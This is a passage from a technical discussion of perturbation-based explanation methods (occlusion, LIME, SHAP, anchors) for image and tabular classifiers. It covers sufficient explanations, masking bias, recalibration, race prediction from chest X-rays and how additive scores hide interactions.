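| Sufficient explanations | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Necessary explanations | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |
| Complete explanation | {A, B} | {A, B} |

Occlusion checks whether each unit is necessary by itself, which is why it misses spare evidence. The search for an anchor stops at the first sufficient set, so it would return one bus and omit the other. The complete explanation includes both buses, but it is the same for both classifiers, and a reader who sees only that explanation can't tell whether either patch alone is enough or both are needed. The full list of sufficient sets would show which is true, as would the full list of necessary sets.

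Kelly and Chockler call a classifier monotonic if a set of pixels that is enough for a label always stays enough when more of the image is restored. They prove that for such a classifier, every sufficient explanation overlaps every necessary one. (If the two sets had no pixel in common, hiding the necessary set would leave the sufficient one visible, and the label would survive.) But image classifiers aren't monotonic. In one of their examples, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled a whole photograph "ladybug". A small set of its pixels was enough for that label, but adding a handful more from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

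A stricter definition therefore requires the set to preserve the label no matter how much of the rest of the input is visible. Anchors, which usually use a threshold of 0.95, fall between the looser definition and this one.

These definitions concern the label, while LIME and SHAP usually explain a number, and this difference can greatly change how local a cause appears. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny sufficient set kept the label, but at a confidence of 0.04, and reproducing the 0.6 took 82 per cent of the image. Across three networks and three collections of photographs, Kelly and Chockler found that sufficient sets averaged about 4 per cent of the image, while complete sets that also matched the original confidence averaged about 53 per cent. By default, the confidence had to match to four decimal places, which is stricter than most users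 would ask for, so the 53 per cent figure probably overstates how much of an image matters. The sizes also depend on how the pixels are ranked, because finding a minimal set is computationally intractable and the program instead adds pixels in ranked order until the conditions hold. Sufficient sets averaged 14 per cent of the image when Kelly and Chockler used LIME's ranking instead of their own.

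### How often a small region is enough

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a paper from Oregon State, tested the locality assumption directly. It took 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, and divided each into a 7 by 7 grid. It then used a beam search, which builds up combinations patch by patch and keeps only the few most promising at each step, to look for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the network's confidence on the full picture.

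About 80 per cent of the photographs had a sufficient set that covered no more than a fifth of the image. About 30 per cent had more than one such set, counting only sets that shared at most one patch with each other. The team concluded that the locality assumption is true for most images.

That 2021 work used an older generation of convolutional networks. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran the same kind of search on 13 networks. Several were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them in every layer. Depending on the network, the average sufficient set had 5.5 to 8.8 patches out of 49, or 11 to 18 per cent of the image. By this measure, the newer designs are about as local as the old ones.

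Networks differ in how they use their patches. Jiang and colleagues took each sufficient set, removed patches one at a time, and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original confidence. ResNet-50 had about 300 of these per image, and Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,300. They call networks like Swin-T compositional because confidence builds up from many patches together and falls gradually as patches are removed. Disjunctive networks need fewer patches and, like the bus classifier, can use any of several combinations. The most important factor was normalisation, the way a network rescales its internal values, which mattered more than whether the network was a transformer. So two networks of similar accuracy can give different occlusion maps for the same photograph, one with many faint scores and the other with almost none.

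The figure of 30 per cent depends heavily on the search. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, compared the grid search with a tool of their own, MultEx, which isn't tied to a grid. Both tools had to find regions with no overlap at all. These are their results for ResNet-50 on 3,923 ImageNet photographs:

| Search | What a region must preserve | Photographs with more than one region |
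|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 90% of the original confidence | 1,166 (30%) |
| MultEx | 90% of the original confidence and the top label | 1,871 (48%) |
| MultEx | the top label, at any confidence | 3,590 (92%) |

Spare evidence is therefore common in this network, and 30 per cent is closer to a lower limit than a best estimate. For a vision transformer, fewer photographs had several sufficient regions. Some of the spare regions were poor evidence for the label. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the sufficient regions included part of the racket. A third showed a piece of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence in "racket" was slightly higher for that region than for the other two. An explanation that reported only the first region would have looked sensible.

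These measurements support a weaker claim than the locality assumption. A small sufficient region shows that the network doesn't need the whole image, but it doesn't show that the cause is in that region. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. If the picture is entirely green, any half of the pixels is a sufficient explanation. If the classifier instead required 24 green patches on a 7 by 7 grid, an entirely green picture would have about 63 trillion such explanations.

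The mean-brightness model from the previous section has the same problem. Suppose a uniform image has brightness 0.6, the baseline is 0.5, and the threshold for the label "bright" is 0.55. Any 8 of the 16 patches are then sufficient for the label, which gives 12,870 sufficient explanations, and removing any 9 patches changes the label. A tool that forbids overlap could show at most two of these explanations, perhaps the left half and the right half, and the reader would mistake a property of the whole image for two separate pieces of evidence.

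ImageNet is also a favourable place to look for local causes, because nearly all its labels name objects. The 80 per cent figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for labels such as "retro" or "overexposed", or for medical scans.

### Race in chest X-rays

A prediction from a chest X-ray can depend on one small part of the image. For a network trained on more than 10,000 X-rays to detect COVID-19, the Oregon State team's heatmaps sometimes marked a printed character in the corner. When the team blurred the chest and left only the character, the network still gave some patients a positive result. The heatmaps had correctly shown what the network was relying on, which led the team to remove such characters from the data. The network then generalised much better.

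Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied a prediction whose evidence isn't confined to a corner of the image. Radiologists widely believe that medical images don't reveal a patient's race. The researchers trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For chest X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the images came from a different hospital system than the training images.

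The researchers first looked for a simple stand-in for race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with 0.65. The average brightness of different tissues gave an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for predicting race from the images at about 0.95.

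The researchers then looked for a specific region of the X-rays behind the network's predictions. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes these experiments in more detail. Five radiologists examined heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's internals to mark the regions behind an output, and found no consistent anatomical pattern. The researchers also hid or isolated parts of the X-rays, then either had the original network classify the altered images or trained a new network on images altered in the same way.

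| Alteration | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 0.93–0.94 |
| Hide the area that the heatmap marked | original | 0.79–0.88 |
| Show everything except the lungs | original | 0.85–0.87 |
| Show only the lungs | original | 0.68–0.74 |
| Black out one cell of a 3 by 3 grid | a new one for each cell | 0.90–0.91 |
| Show only one cell, enlarged to full size | a new one for each cell | 0.60–0.88 |

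These are the figures from the 2021 version. The published paper gives 0.67 as the lowest AUC after hiding the marked area.

Retraining changes what a result means. When the original network keeps an AUC of 0.79 without the marked area, we learn that it can still use other parts of the X-ray. When a new network trained without the top left cell reaches 0.91, we learn that the other eight cells contain enough information to predict race, but not whether the original network relied on the top left cell. It may have, because nothing in its training forced it to do without that cell.

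In the 2021 figures, the three cells in the top row of the image, each one ninth of the whole, gave 0.87 or 0.88. The middle row gave 0.81 or 0.82, and the bottom row between 0.60 and 0.75. Gichoya and colleagues write that in most cases one ninth of the image gave almost the same performance as the whole, which is a generous description of these figures. Still, a network given only the top left corner of a chest X-ray does far better than guessing.

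Removing frequencies instead of regions of the image didn't isolate the cause either. The researchers filtered out low frequencies, which carry the broad structure of an image, and trained new networks on what was left. These networks still did well on images that the team's radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays. Networks trained without the high frequencies also did well until the blur was severe.

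Evidence can be spread over an image without being holistic. Gichoya and colleagues infer from the lung experiment that the networks probably combine information from all parts of the image. They must do so to some extent, since they performed worse with only the lungs or only the rest of the image than with the full image. But most of the information survives in a crop of one ninth of the image, which would lose any property that needs the whole picture, such as the size of the heart relative to the chest. This suggests that the evidence is distributed, with many parts each carrying much of the same information.

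Graininess and contrast are properties of the whole input that survive in any crop, so the grid results can't show whether the prediction depends on a uniform property like these or on many separate local clues. Gichoya and colleagues tested only one such property by itself, average brightness.

If each cell has substitutes, hiding any one cell barely changes the output, so occlusion gives low scores everywhere. A hospital that checked its model this way for signs of race could wrongly conclude that there were none. Gichoya and colleagues found that the information is as hard to remove as it is to locate. They recommend comparing a model's performance across racial groups, which doesn't require knowing where the information is.

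### What masks add to an image

When the researchers hid the marked area, the AUC for Black and White patients fell from 0.94 to 0.79. Part of that fall must come from lost evidence, but part may come from the rectangle itself, since the network's training images had no rectangles over the chest. The experiment can't separate these two effects, and neither can any method that fills gaps with a baseline.

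In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how large the second part can be. They blacked out 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's labels. When they hid part of a photograph of a flatworm, the label became "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. This happened whether they hid the most relevant squares, the least relevant ones or a random selection. When they hid a random half of each image, the network's labels across the collection shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a black grid somewhat resembles. They call this effect missingness bias.

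Hiding a quarter of the image introduced enough bias that most of the labels no longer had much to do with its content. LIME's random masks commonly hide about half the units, so most of the data used to fit its surrogate can come from images affected in this way.

Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the same predictions with eight different baseline colours and checked how far the top-scoring units agreed. For ResNet-50, the agreement was almost as low as between random explanations. They then removed the top-scoring units and counted how often the label changed, which is a common test of whether an explanation has found the units that matter. The label changed about equally often whether they used LIME's explanation of the network itself, explanations taken from two other networks, or random scores. The masks did so much damage that this test couldn't be used to tell a real explanation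 from a random one.

That last result reflects the test as much as it reflects LIME, because if hiding almost anything changes the label, even a good ranking will look no better than chance. When Kelly and Chockler instead restored pixels in the order LIME ranked them, the label returned with 14 per cent of the image on average, so the ranking probably does contain some information. But maps made with different baseline colours still disagree, and a user who sees only one map cannot tell how much of it would stay the same with another colour.

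Damage from masks is a greater problem when the cause is non-local. Suppose a black square lowers the output by up to 0.05 wherever it is placed, depending on the edges it creates. If the cause is a dog's face that contributes 0.6, the face still stands out. But if the evidence has ten substitutes, hiding any one of them doesn't lower the output, so the map shows only the effects of the black squares. The map still won't look blank once a plotting program has stretched the scores.

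### Leaving patches out, retraining and recalibrating

Vision transformers let researchers remove a patch of an image without replacing it. A transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and it can process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore remove a patch by dropping its token. A convolutional network can't do this because its filters need an unbroken image.

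With this change, a small transformer called ViT-S kept its original label even when large parts of the image were missing. When the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old: for one version of the flatworm picture, it was "sea slug". LIME's explanations also passed the test that they had failed on ResNet-50. Removing the units that scored highest for this network changed its label sooner than removing those chosen for another network, and random choices did little. (The explanations also agreed perfectly across baseline colours, but only because there was no longer a baseline to colour.)

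Dropping tokens requires access to the network's code, so a method that uses it is no longer strictly model-agnostic. Nor does it work with a convolutional network or a commercial system that only accepts whole images. The alternative in those cases is to retrain the network on images with half the patches blacked out. Jain and colleagues found that this largely removed the damage masks did to ResNet-50's predictions, and that the removal test could then be used to recognise the network's own explanations. But the retrained network is a different network, as in the X-ray study, so explaining its predictions may not show a bank or hospital why the model it actually used made a decision last year.

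A more recent remedy corrects the model's confidence without changing the model itself. A calibrated model is right in 80 per cent of the cases where it is 80 per cent confident. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that models often lose this calibration on masked inputs. This matters because LIME and SHAP treat every change in the output as a meaningful change in probability.

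Their main theorem concerns how much a set of units $S$ helps a model to predict labels across a whole dataset. They measure this by the fall in the model's average loss (its penalty for poor predictions) when $S$ is visible, compared with when nothing is. With the standard loss for classifiers, this predictive power is

$$\text{power}(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing\big)}_{\text{bias of the baseline}} + \underbrace{I\big(f_S; Y\big)}_{\text{information about the label}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}} .$$

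$f_S$ is the model's output when only $S$ is visible, $Y$ is the true label, and $P_Y$ gives the overall frequency of each label. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A user wants to know only the middle term. The first term depends on how far the output for a fully masked input is from $P_Y$. The last makes a set of units look less useful than it is because the model is overconfident or underconfident when the other units are missing.

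The correction, called ReCalX, adjusts the model's raw scores $z_k$ before they become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)} .$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Ordinary calibration uses a single temperature, fitted on unaltered inputs. ReCalX groups masked copies into ranges by the share of units removed and fits a separate temperature for each range. In the experiments, 200 labelled examples with ten masked copies each were enough to fit the temperature for one range.

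With blacked-out patches, correction reduced the worst calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013 for ResNet-50 and from 0.262 to 0.008 for a vision transformer. Using a single temperature instead raised the transformer's error to 0.306. The baseline also had a large effect. When patches were blurred rather than blacked out, the transformer's worst error was only 0.037 before any correction.

Better calibration improved the explanations, but by less. Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs and measured how much the explanations changed. Calibration reduced the average change in LIME's explanations from 1.35 to 1.19 for ResNet-50 and from 1.50 to 1.16 for the transformer. They also ranked the columns of several tables by average SHAP score, deleted the top columns and retrained the model. On an electricity dataset, deleting the top three columns raised the loss by 33 per cent when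 they were ranked by the corrected scores and 24 per cent when ranked by the original ones. This is good evidence that the corrected scores are more reliable about the label, since retraining shows which columns carry information, but weaker evidence about what the original model was using.

A second theorem, meant for individual explanations, guarantees very little. It bounds the average squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model by twice the worst calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. For a 95 per cent guarantee, the second term alone is about 4.9. SHAP scores for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so a squared difference cannot exceed 4, and the bound would hold for any two sets of scores. The case for recalibrating individual explanations therefore rests on the experiments.

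ReCalX also preserves the ranking of the labels by design. If black squares over an image of a flatworm make the network classify it as a crossword puzzle, the corrected network has lower confidence in that label but still ranks it first. ReCalX therefore doesn't help methods that use only the top label, such as anchors.

### When the mask changes the property itself

All three remedies aim to make a masked copy behave like an image with a part missing. That may not be useful when the prediction depends on a property of the whole image. A mask can alter the brightness, contrast or frequency content of the entire image, so removing a patch can also change the property that the patch was supposed to help explain.

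Take a model that labels an image "evenly lit" when the standard deviation of its 16 patch brightnesses is below 0.1. Every patch in the image has a brightness of 0.6, so the standard deviation is 0 and the image gets the label. With a black baseline, a copy with $k$ hidden patches has a standard deviation of

$$0.6\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{16}\Big(1-\tfrac{k}{16}\Big)},$$

which is 0.145 for one hidden patch and 0.3 for eight. All 65,534 partly masked copies lose the label. If the output is 1 for "evenly lit" and 0 otherwise, occlusion gives every patch the maximum score of 1, and each patch is a necessary explanation by itself. When all sixteen patches are hidden, the image is evenly black and the label returns. The sufficient explanation is therefore the empty set, an outcome that Kelly and Chockler's definition allows for whenever a blank image gets the original label. According to these results,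 every patch is indispensable and none is needed.

Now change the baseline from black to a mid-grey of 0.5. The standard deviation never rises above 0.05, no copy loses the label, and every patch scores 0. The model, the image and the patches are the same as before, and the choice of grey over black has moved every score from one end of the scale to the other. (SHAP's habit of drawing the baseline from other data doesn't escape this, because the result then depends on how bright those data are.)

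The remedies don't identify the cause of the prediction either. If the model were a transformer that measured evenness over the tokens it received, dropping tokens would leave a smaller set of equally bright patches. The label would stay the same after every removal, and all the scores would be 0, as with the grey baseline. A model retrained on masked images might learn to ignore black squares, with the same result. Recalibration would lower the model's confidence that the masked copies were unevenly lit, but it wouldn't change their labels.

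Dropping tokens removes a real error here, since the black squares create contrast that the photograph never had. But all the scores are then zero, as they are when occlusion is applied to the two school buses or to a model that ignores the image. As with the fading sepia tint, finding the cause would require changing the property itself gradually, which no mask does. One way would be to darken one side of the picture a little at a time.

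## When parts matter only together: how one score per part divides a joint effect

Even if the units are well chosen and masking introduces no errors, so that every output in the table of $v(S)$ is correct, LIME and SHAP still have to reduce $2^d$ outputs to $d$ scores. This lost no information for the toy bank, because its model was a sum. When a prediction depends on a combination of units, the scores divide a joint effect among those units, and very different models can have identical scores.

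### Three models, one explanation

Three models take an input with two units, A and B. All three output 0 when both units are missing and 1 when both are present, but their outputs differ when only one is present.

| Model | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{A\})$ | $v(\{B\})$ | $v(\{A,B\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds one half | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

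The skunk picture and its caption are a case of "both needed", and the two school buses are a case of "either suffices". Two units can arrive in only two orders, so Shapley's formula shrinks to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big].$$

For "both needed", A's score is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$. For "either suffices" it is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12$, and for "each adds one half" it is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. B gets the same score in each case, so all three models have the explanation (½, ½). These scores don't show whether removing the caption would lower the output to 0, lower it to ½ or leave it at 1.

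A and B are interchangeable in all three models, so any method, not just Shapley's, must return ½ and ½ if it gives interchangeable units equal scores and makes the scores add up to the total.

In the user study by Lundberg and Lee, a model's sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom $\tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot (2-5) = 1$. A doctor who sees "cough: +1" would expect the score to fall when the cough clears up, but it rises from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the output of 2 between the symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split, which they count in SHAP's favour. This is decent evidence that people find the split fair, but Lundberg and Lee did not ask them to predict the score of a patient with only a cough.

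*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two models of numerical columns, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. Both output 3 for the input (1, 1, 1), and if the columns are independent and average zero, SHAP gives every column a score of 1 in both models. But raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 lifts the output to 4 in the first model and 5 in the second. An applicant using the scores to decide which column to improve could not learn of this difference from them.

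### Where the joint effect goes

Any model of two units can be written exactly as

$$v = v(\varnothing) + a\,z_A + b\,z_B + I\,z_A z_B, \qquad I = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

where $z$ is 1 for a unit that the copy keeps and 0 otherwise, $a$ and $b$ are the effects of each unit alone, and $I$ is the interaction. "Both needed" has $a = b = 0$ and $I = 1$. "Either suffices" has $a = b = 1$ and $I = -1$, because the second bus adds nothing to the first. An additive explanation has no place for the product term, so each method has to put $I$ somewhere else.

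| Method | Scores for A and B | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each unit alone | $a$ and $b$ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| SHAP | $a + I/2$ and $b + I/2$ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Occlusion | $a + I$ and $b + I$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Restore A, then B | $a$ and $b + I$ | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

The rows agree when $I = 0$. Otherwise they disagree, and each is correct by its own definition. This is why Tan and colleagues remark that a non-additive model has no single additive explanation. They cite simulated genetic data on which several importance measures, including SHAP, found the genes with the largest individual effects but disagreed about genes that act in combination.

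The disagreement can extend to the sign of a score. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) trained a random forest on the Titanic passenger list. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 per cent chance of survival, and they explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down. Break Down restores the columns in one chosen order and reports how the prediction changes at each step.

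| Method | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Break Down: sex, class, age | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The effect of travelling in second class depends on the passenger's age. It lowers the forest's estimate by 7 points for a male passenger of unknown age but raises it by 48 for a small boy. We can work out the size of this interaction from the two Break Down rows. For a passenger known to be male, age alone adds 27 points and class alone subtracts 7, but together they add 75, so about 55 points come from the combination. SHAP spreads those points over age and class. LIME's row is harder to compare because its weights need not add up to the prediction, but a negative weight for being two years old is hard to defend however the weights are interpreted.

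Joint effects are common in tabular models. Gosiewska and Biecek trained four kinds of tree model on 28 public datasets and explained 50 predictions from each model, 5,600 in all. Their program reports a pair of columns only if its joint effect is larger than the separate effect of either column. They write that about 71 per cent of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables come to 2,036, or 36 per cent. By the same counts, the figure for random forests is 51 per cent. Some of these are false alarms, since the program reported pairs in 15 per cent of the explanations of boosted trees too shallow to contain any interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data.

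### From two units to ten

The more units a joint effect depends on, the less well a sum of separate scores describes it. Suppose the output is 1 if all $n$ units are present and 0 otherwise, and that LIME draws its masks uniformly, keeping each unit independently with probability 1/2. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate accounts for. Its value here can be derived in four steps.

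1. The output is 1 for one mask in $2^n$, so its variance is $2^{-n}(1 - 2^{-n})$.
2. The coin tosses are independent, so the best weight for a unit is the average output of copies that keep it minus the average output of copies that lack it. That is $w = 2^{-(n-1)} - 0$.
3. Each $z_i$ has a variance of ¼, so the $n$ terms of the surrogate together account for a variance of $n \cdot w^2 \cdot \tfrac14 = n\,2^{-2n}$.
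4. Dividing this by the total variance gives

$$R^2 = \frac{n\,2^{-2n}}{2^{-n}(1-2^{-n})} = \frac{n}{2^n - 1}.$$

| Units, all needed | $R^2$ | LIME weight per unit | SHAP score per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.063 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.002 | 0.1 |

No other choice of weights does better, because regression finds the best ones. A model for which any one of $n$ units is enough has the same $R^2$, since swapping "kept" with "removed" and 0 with 1 turns one model into the other. The next section covers general lower bounds on the error of models that treat units separately.

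A sum can also miss the cause entirely. Let the output be 1 when the number of units kept is odd and 0 when it is even, a rule known as parity. With at least two units, half of the copies that keep unit $i$ have an odd total and half an even one, so their average output is ½. The same is true of the copies without unit $i$. The weight is therefore $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$ for every unit, and $R^2$ is zero.

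For SHAP, restore the units in random order. Unit $i$ is equally likely to arrive at each position $k$ from 1 to $n$. At an odd position it raises the output from 0 to 1, and at an even position it lowers it from 1 to 0, so

$$\phi_i = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k-1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n \text{ is even,}\\ 1/n & \text{if } n \text{ is odd.}\end{cases}$$

With ten units, a model whose output changes whenever any single unit changes gets ten zeros from both methods, the same as a model that ignores its input. With eleven units, SHAP gives each one 1/11, the same as for a model that needs all eleven. Adding a score for each pair does not help. For parity over three units, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that the established pair scores are either zero or a spurious plus or minus ¼.

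Parity over many units is a mathematician's example, but parity over two, better known as exclusive-or, describes any model that checks whether two things match, and one of the image benchmarks described later uses it. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar and colleagues imagine an admissions model $f = g + d - 2gd$, in which gender $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is 1 or −1 for two departments. The model admits an applicant when $f$ is above zero, which happens only when $g$ and $d$ have opposite signs. A woman who applies to department 1 gets $f = 0$ and a rejection. A man who applies to the same department gets 2 and a place. If both columns average zero, her table of outputs is

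$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{g\}) = 1, \quad v(\{d\}) = 1, \quad v(\{g,d\}) = 0,$$

which is two-unit parity, and SHAP gives her gender a score of exactly 0. An auditor who searched the scores for discrimination would clear the model.

### What LIME's weighting changes

LIME normally weights each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, so copies closer to the original input count more. If $D$ is the straight-line distance between masks, $D^2$ is the number of units removed, so each further removal multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor $r = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$. The regression then gives the same result as if each unit stayed in the copy with probability $p = 1/(1+r)$. In the two-unit notation, LIME's score is $a + pI$, which equals SHAP's when $p$ is ½ and approaches occlusion's as $p$ nears 1.

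For a model that needs all $n$ units, the weight per unit becomes $p^{\,n-1}$ and the fit

$$R^2 = \frac{n\,p^{\,n-1}(1-p)}{1-p^{\,n}} .$$

With ten units, $R^2$ rises from 1 per cent at $p = 0.5$ to 59 per cent at 0.9 and 96 per cent at 0.99. The weight per unit rises from 0.002 to 0.39 and then 0.91. For a model in which any one of the ten units is enough, the weights instead approach zero as $p$ rises. LIME with a narrow width $\sigma$ can therefore distinguish these two cases, while SHAP gives both the same scores.

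At $p = 0.99$, nearly all the weight lies on copies with at most one unit missing. The surrogate is accurate for those copies but less accurate further from the input. For a copy with five units missing, it predicts about −3.6, when the true output is 0. Like occlusion, it also misses redundant evidence. Users set $\sigma$, which determines how much of each interaction goes into the scores, usually without knowing that there is an interaction to divide.

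The fit also depends on how LIME samples. Ribeiro and colleagues first pick at random how many units to keep, then choose which ones, which produces nearly full and nearly empty copies far more often than coin tosses would. If every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, this alone raises the fit for "all ten needed" from 1 to 25 per cent, though the model is no more additive.

### What an anchor returns

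Anchors can keep a joint cause together, as in the "not" and "bad" example. Suppose each unit stays in a copy with probability one half. If the model needs both A and B, the empty rule has a precision of ¼, a rule that fixes only A has ½, and only the rule "A and B" reaches 1. If either unit suffices, fixing one is enough and the search stops there. The two models with the same SHAP scores therefore get different explanations, "A and B" for the first and "A" for the second.

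The model in which each unit adds ½ needs a threshold to turn its output into a label. If the label requires an output above ½, the anchor is "A and B". If ½ is enough, the anchor is a single unit. A rule with two conditions therefore does not prove an interaction. One of the loan rules in the anchors paper by Ribeiro and colleagues predicts a good loan if the FICO score is between 649 and 699 and the amount is between $5,400 and $10,000. The model may contain an interaction between score and amount, or it may add a separate contribution from each and compare the total with a threshold.

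An anchor can also omit a joint cause. *A Sea of Words* (2022) analyses a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". For a review with all three words, an exhaustive version of the method provably returns "good" alone. The paper considers this a satisfying property because the method selects the shortest rule. But the rule only partly helps a reader who wants to predict the model's next label, because it doesn't show that "not" and "bad" together would also have been enough.

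When all $n$ units are needed, a rule that omits even one has a precision of at most ½, so the anchor must list every unit. Its coverage is then $2^{-n}$, which is one copy in 1,024 for ten units and about one in a million for twenty. Such a rule means only that an input matching this one in every unit will get the same label, which is true of any model. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) sets the limit at half the document and calls an explanation longer than that "factually uninterpretable". A reader can at least see that a twenty-condition rule is useless, which is harder to see from twenty SHAP scores of 0.05. But the reader can't tell from the length alone that the prediction depends on all the units together, since ordinary borderline predictions may also need longer anchors, as Ribeiro and colleagues note.

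The rule is also hard to find, because the basic search chooses conditions only by how much they raise precision. With parity, precision stays at ½ until every relevant unit is in the rule, so the search has no basis for choosing conditions before the last step. Suppose two of ten units form an exclusive-or and the other eight are irrelevant. The search adds conditions more or less at random until it includes one of the two, and then finds the other at once. The rule therefore has 4.7 conditions on average, 2.7 of them irrelevant. Carrying several candidate rules at once improves the odds, but precision still can't guide the choices before the last step.

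### Fair shares and missing warnings

Defenders of additive scores can reply that the Shapley value is meant for dividing joint effects. If two partners earn a profit that neither could have earned alone, giving each half is sensible, and the Shapley axioms justify that division. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) presents the value as a principled way to account for interactions, which a method that scores each word by itself would ignore. Its example is a film review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Scoring "heartwarming" by itself leaves out the "not" that negates it.

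That defence is right that a Shapley value includes a unit's effect in every context. But the value averages those effects, and the separate effects can't be recovered from the average. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values can't be used to assess synergies or redundancies among features.

The axioms are also less compelling than the word "unique" suggests. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the classical proof needs all its axioms, including additivity, which requires the scores for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the scores for each. (Lundberg and Lee's proof uses consistency instead and arrives at the same formula.) Game theorists have called additivity "mathematically convenient". Without it, the remaining axioms also allow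 a rule that gives zero to units that never matter and divides the total equally among the others. That rule explains a sum poorly. For the toy bank's applicant, it would give income, debt and years in the job 4.33 points each, even though her short time in the job counted against her.

Kumar and colleagues point out that SHAP does much the same to a product. If a model multiplies $d$ independent columns that each average zero, $v(S)$ is zero for every set except the full one, so every column gets the same score, $f(x)/d$, however much their values differ. For the input (100, 0.01), the output is 1 and both columns get ½, although raising the second column by 1 would add 100 to the output and raising the first by 1 would add only 0.01.

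*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones. How serious this is depends on what "relevant" means. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set may still shift the average output, so giving it a non-zero score isn't obviously wrong. Giving a relevant feature a score of zero is harder to justify.

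A more modest defence is that some models have no good additive explanation, and that it is enough to warn the user when this happens. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they conceded that a model may be too non-linear, even near one input, for any linear explanation to be faithful, but noted that the program can estimate the surrogate's faithfulness on the altered copies and show it to the user. When ten units are all needed, an $R^2$ of 1 per cent is a clear warning. Two years later, in the anchors paper, the same three researchers complained that linear explanations don't indicate how faithful they are, so evidently users still weren't being shown the warning.

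Even when displayed, the warning has limits. "Both needed" and "either suffices" have the same $R^2$ of two thirds with uniform masks, so the figure can show that something is missing but not what. A narrower width can also raise it to 96 per cent, as above. And a good fit doesn't guarantee good scores. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared explanation methods on models whose true contributions they could calculate. Across datasets and models, the rank correlation between a method's accuracy in reproducing the output and the faithfulness of its scores ranged from 0.2 to 1.0.

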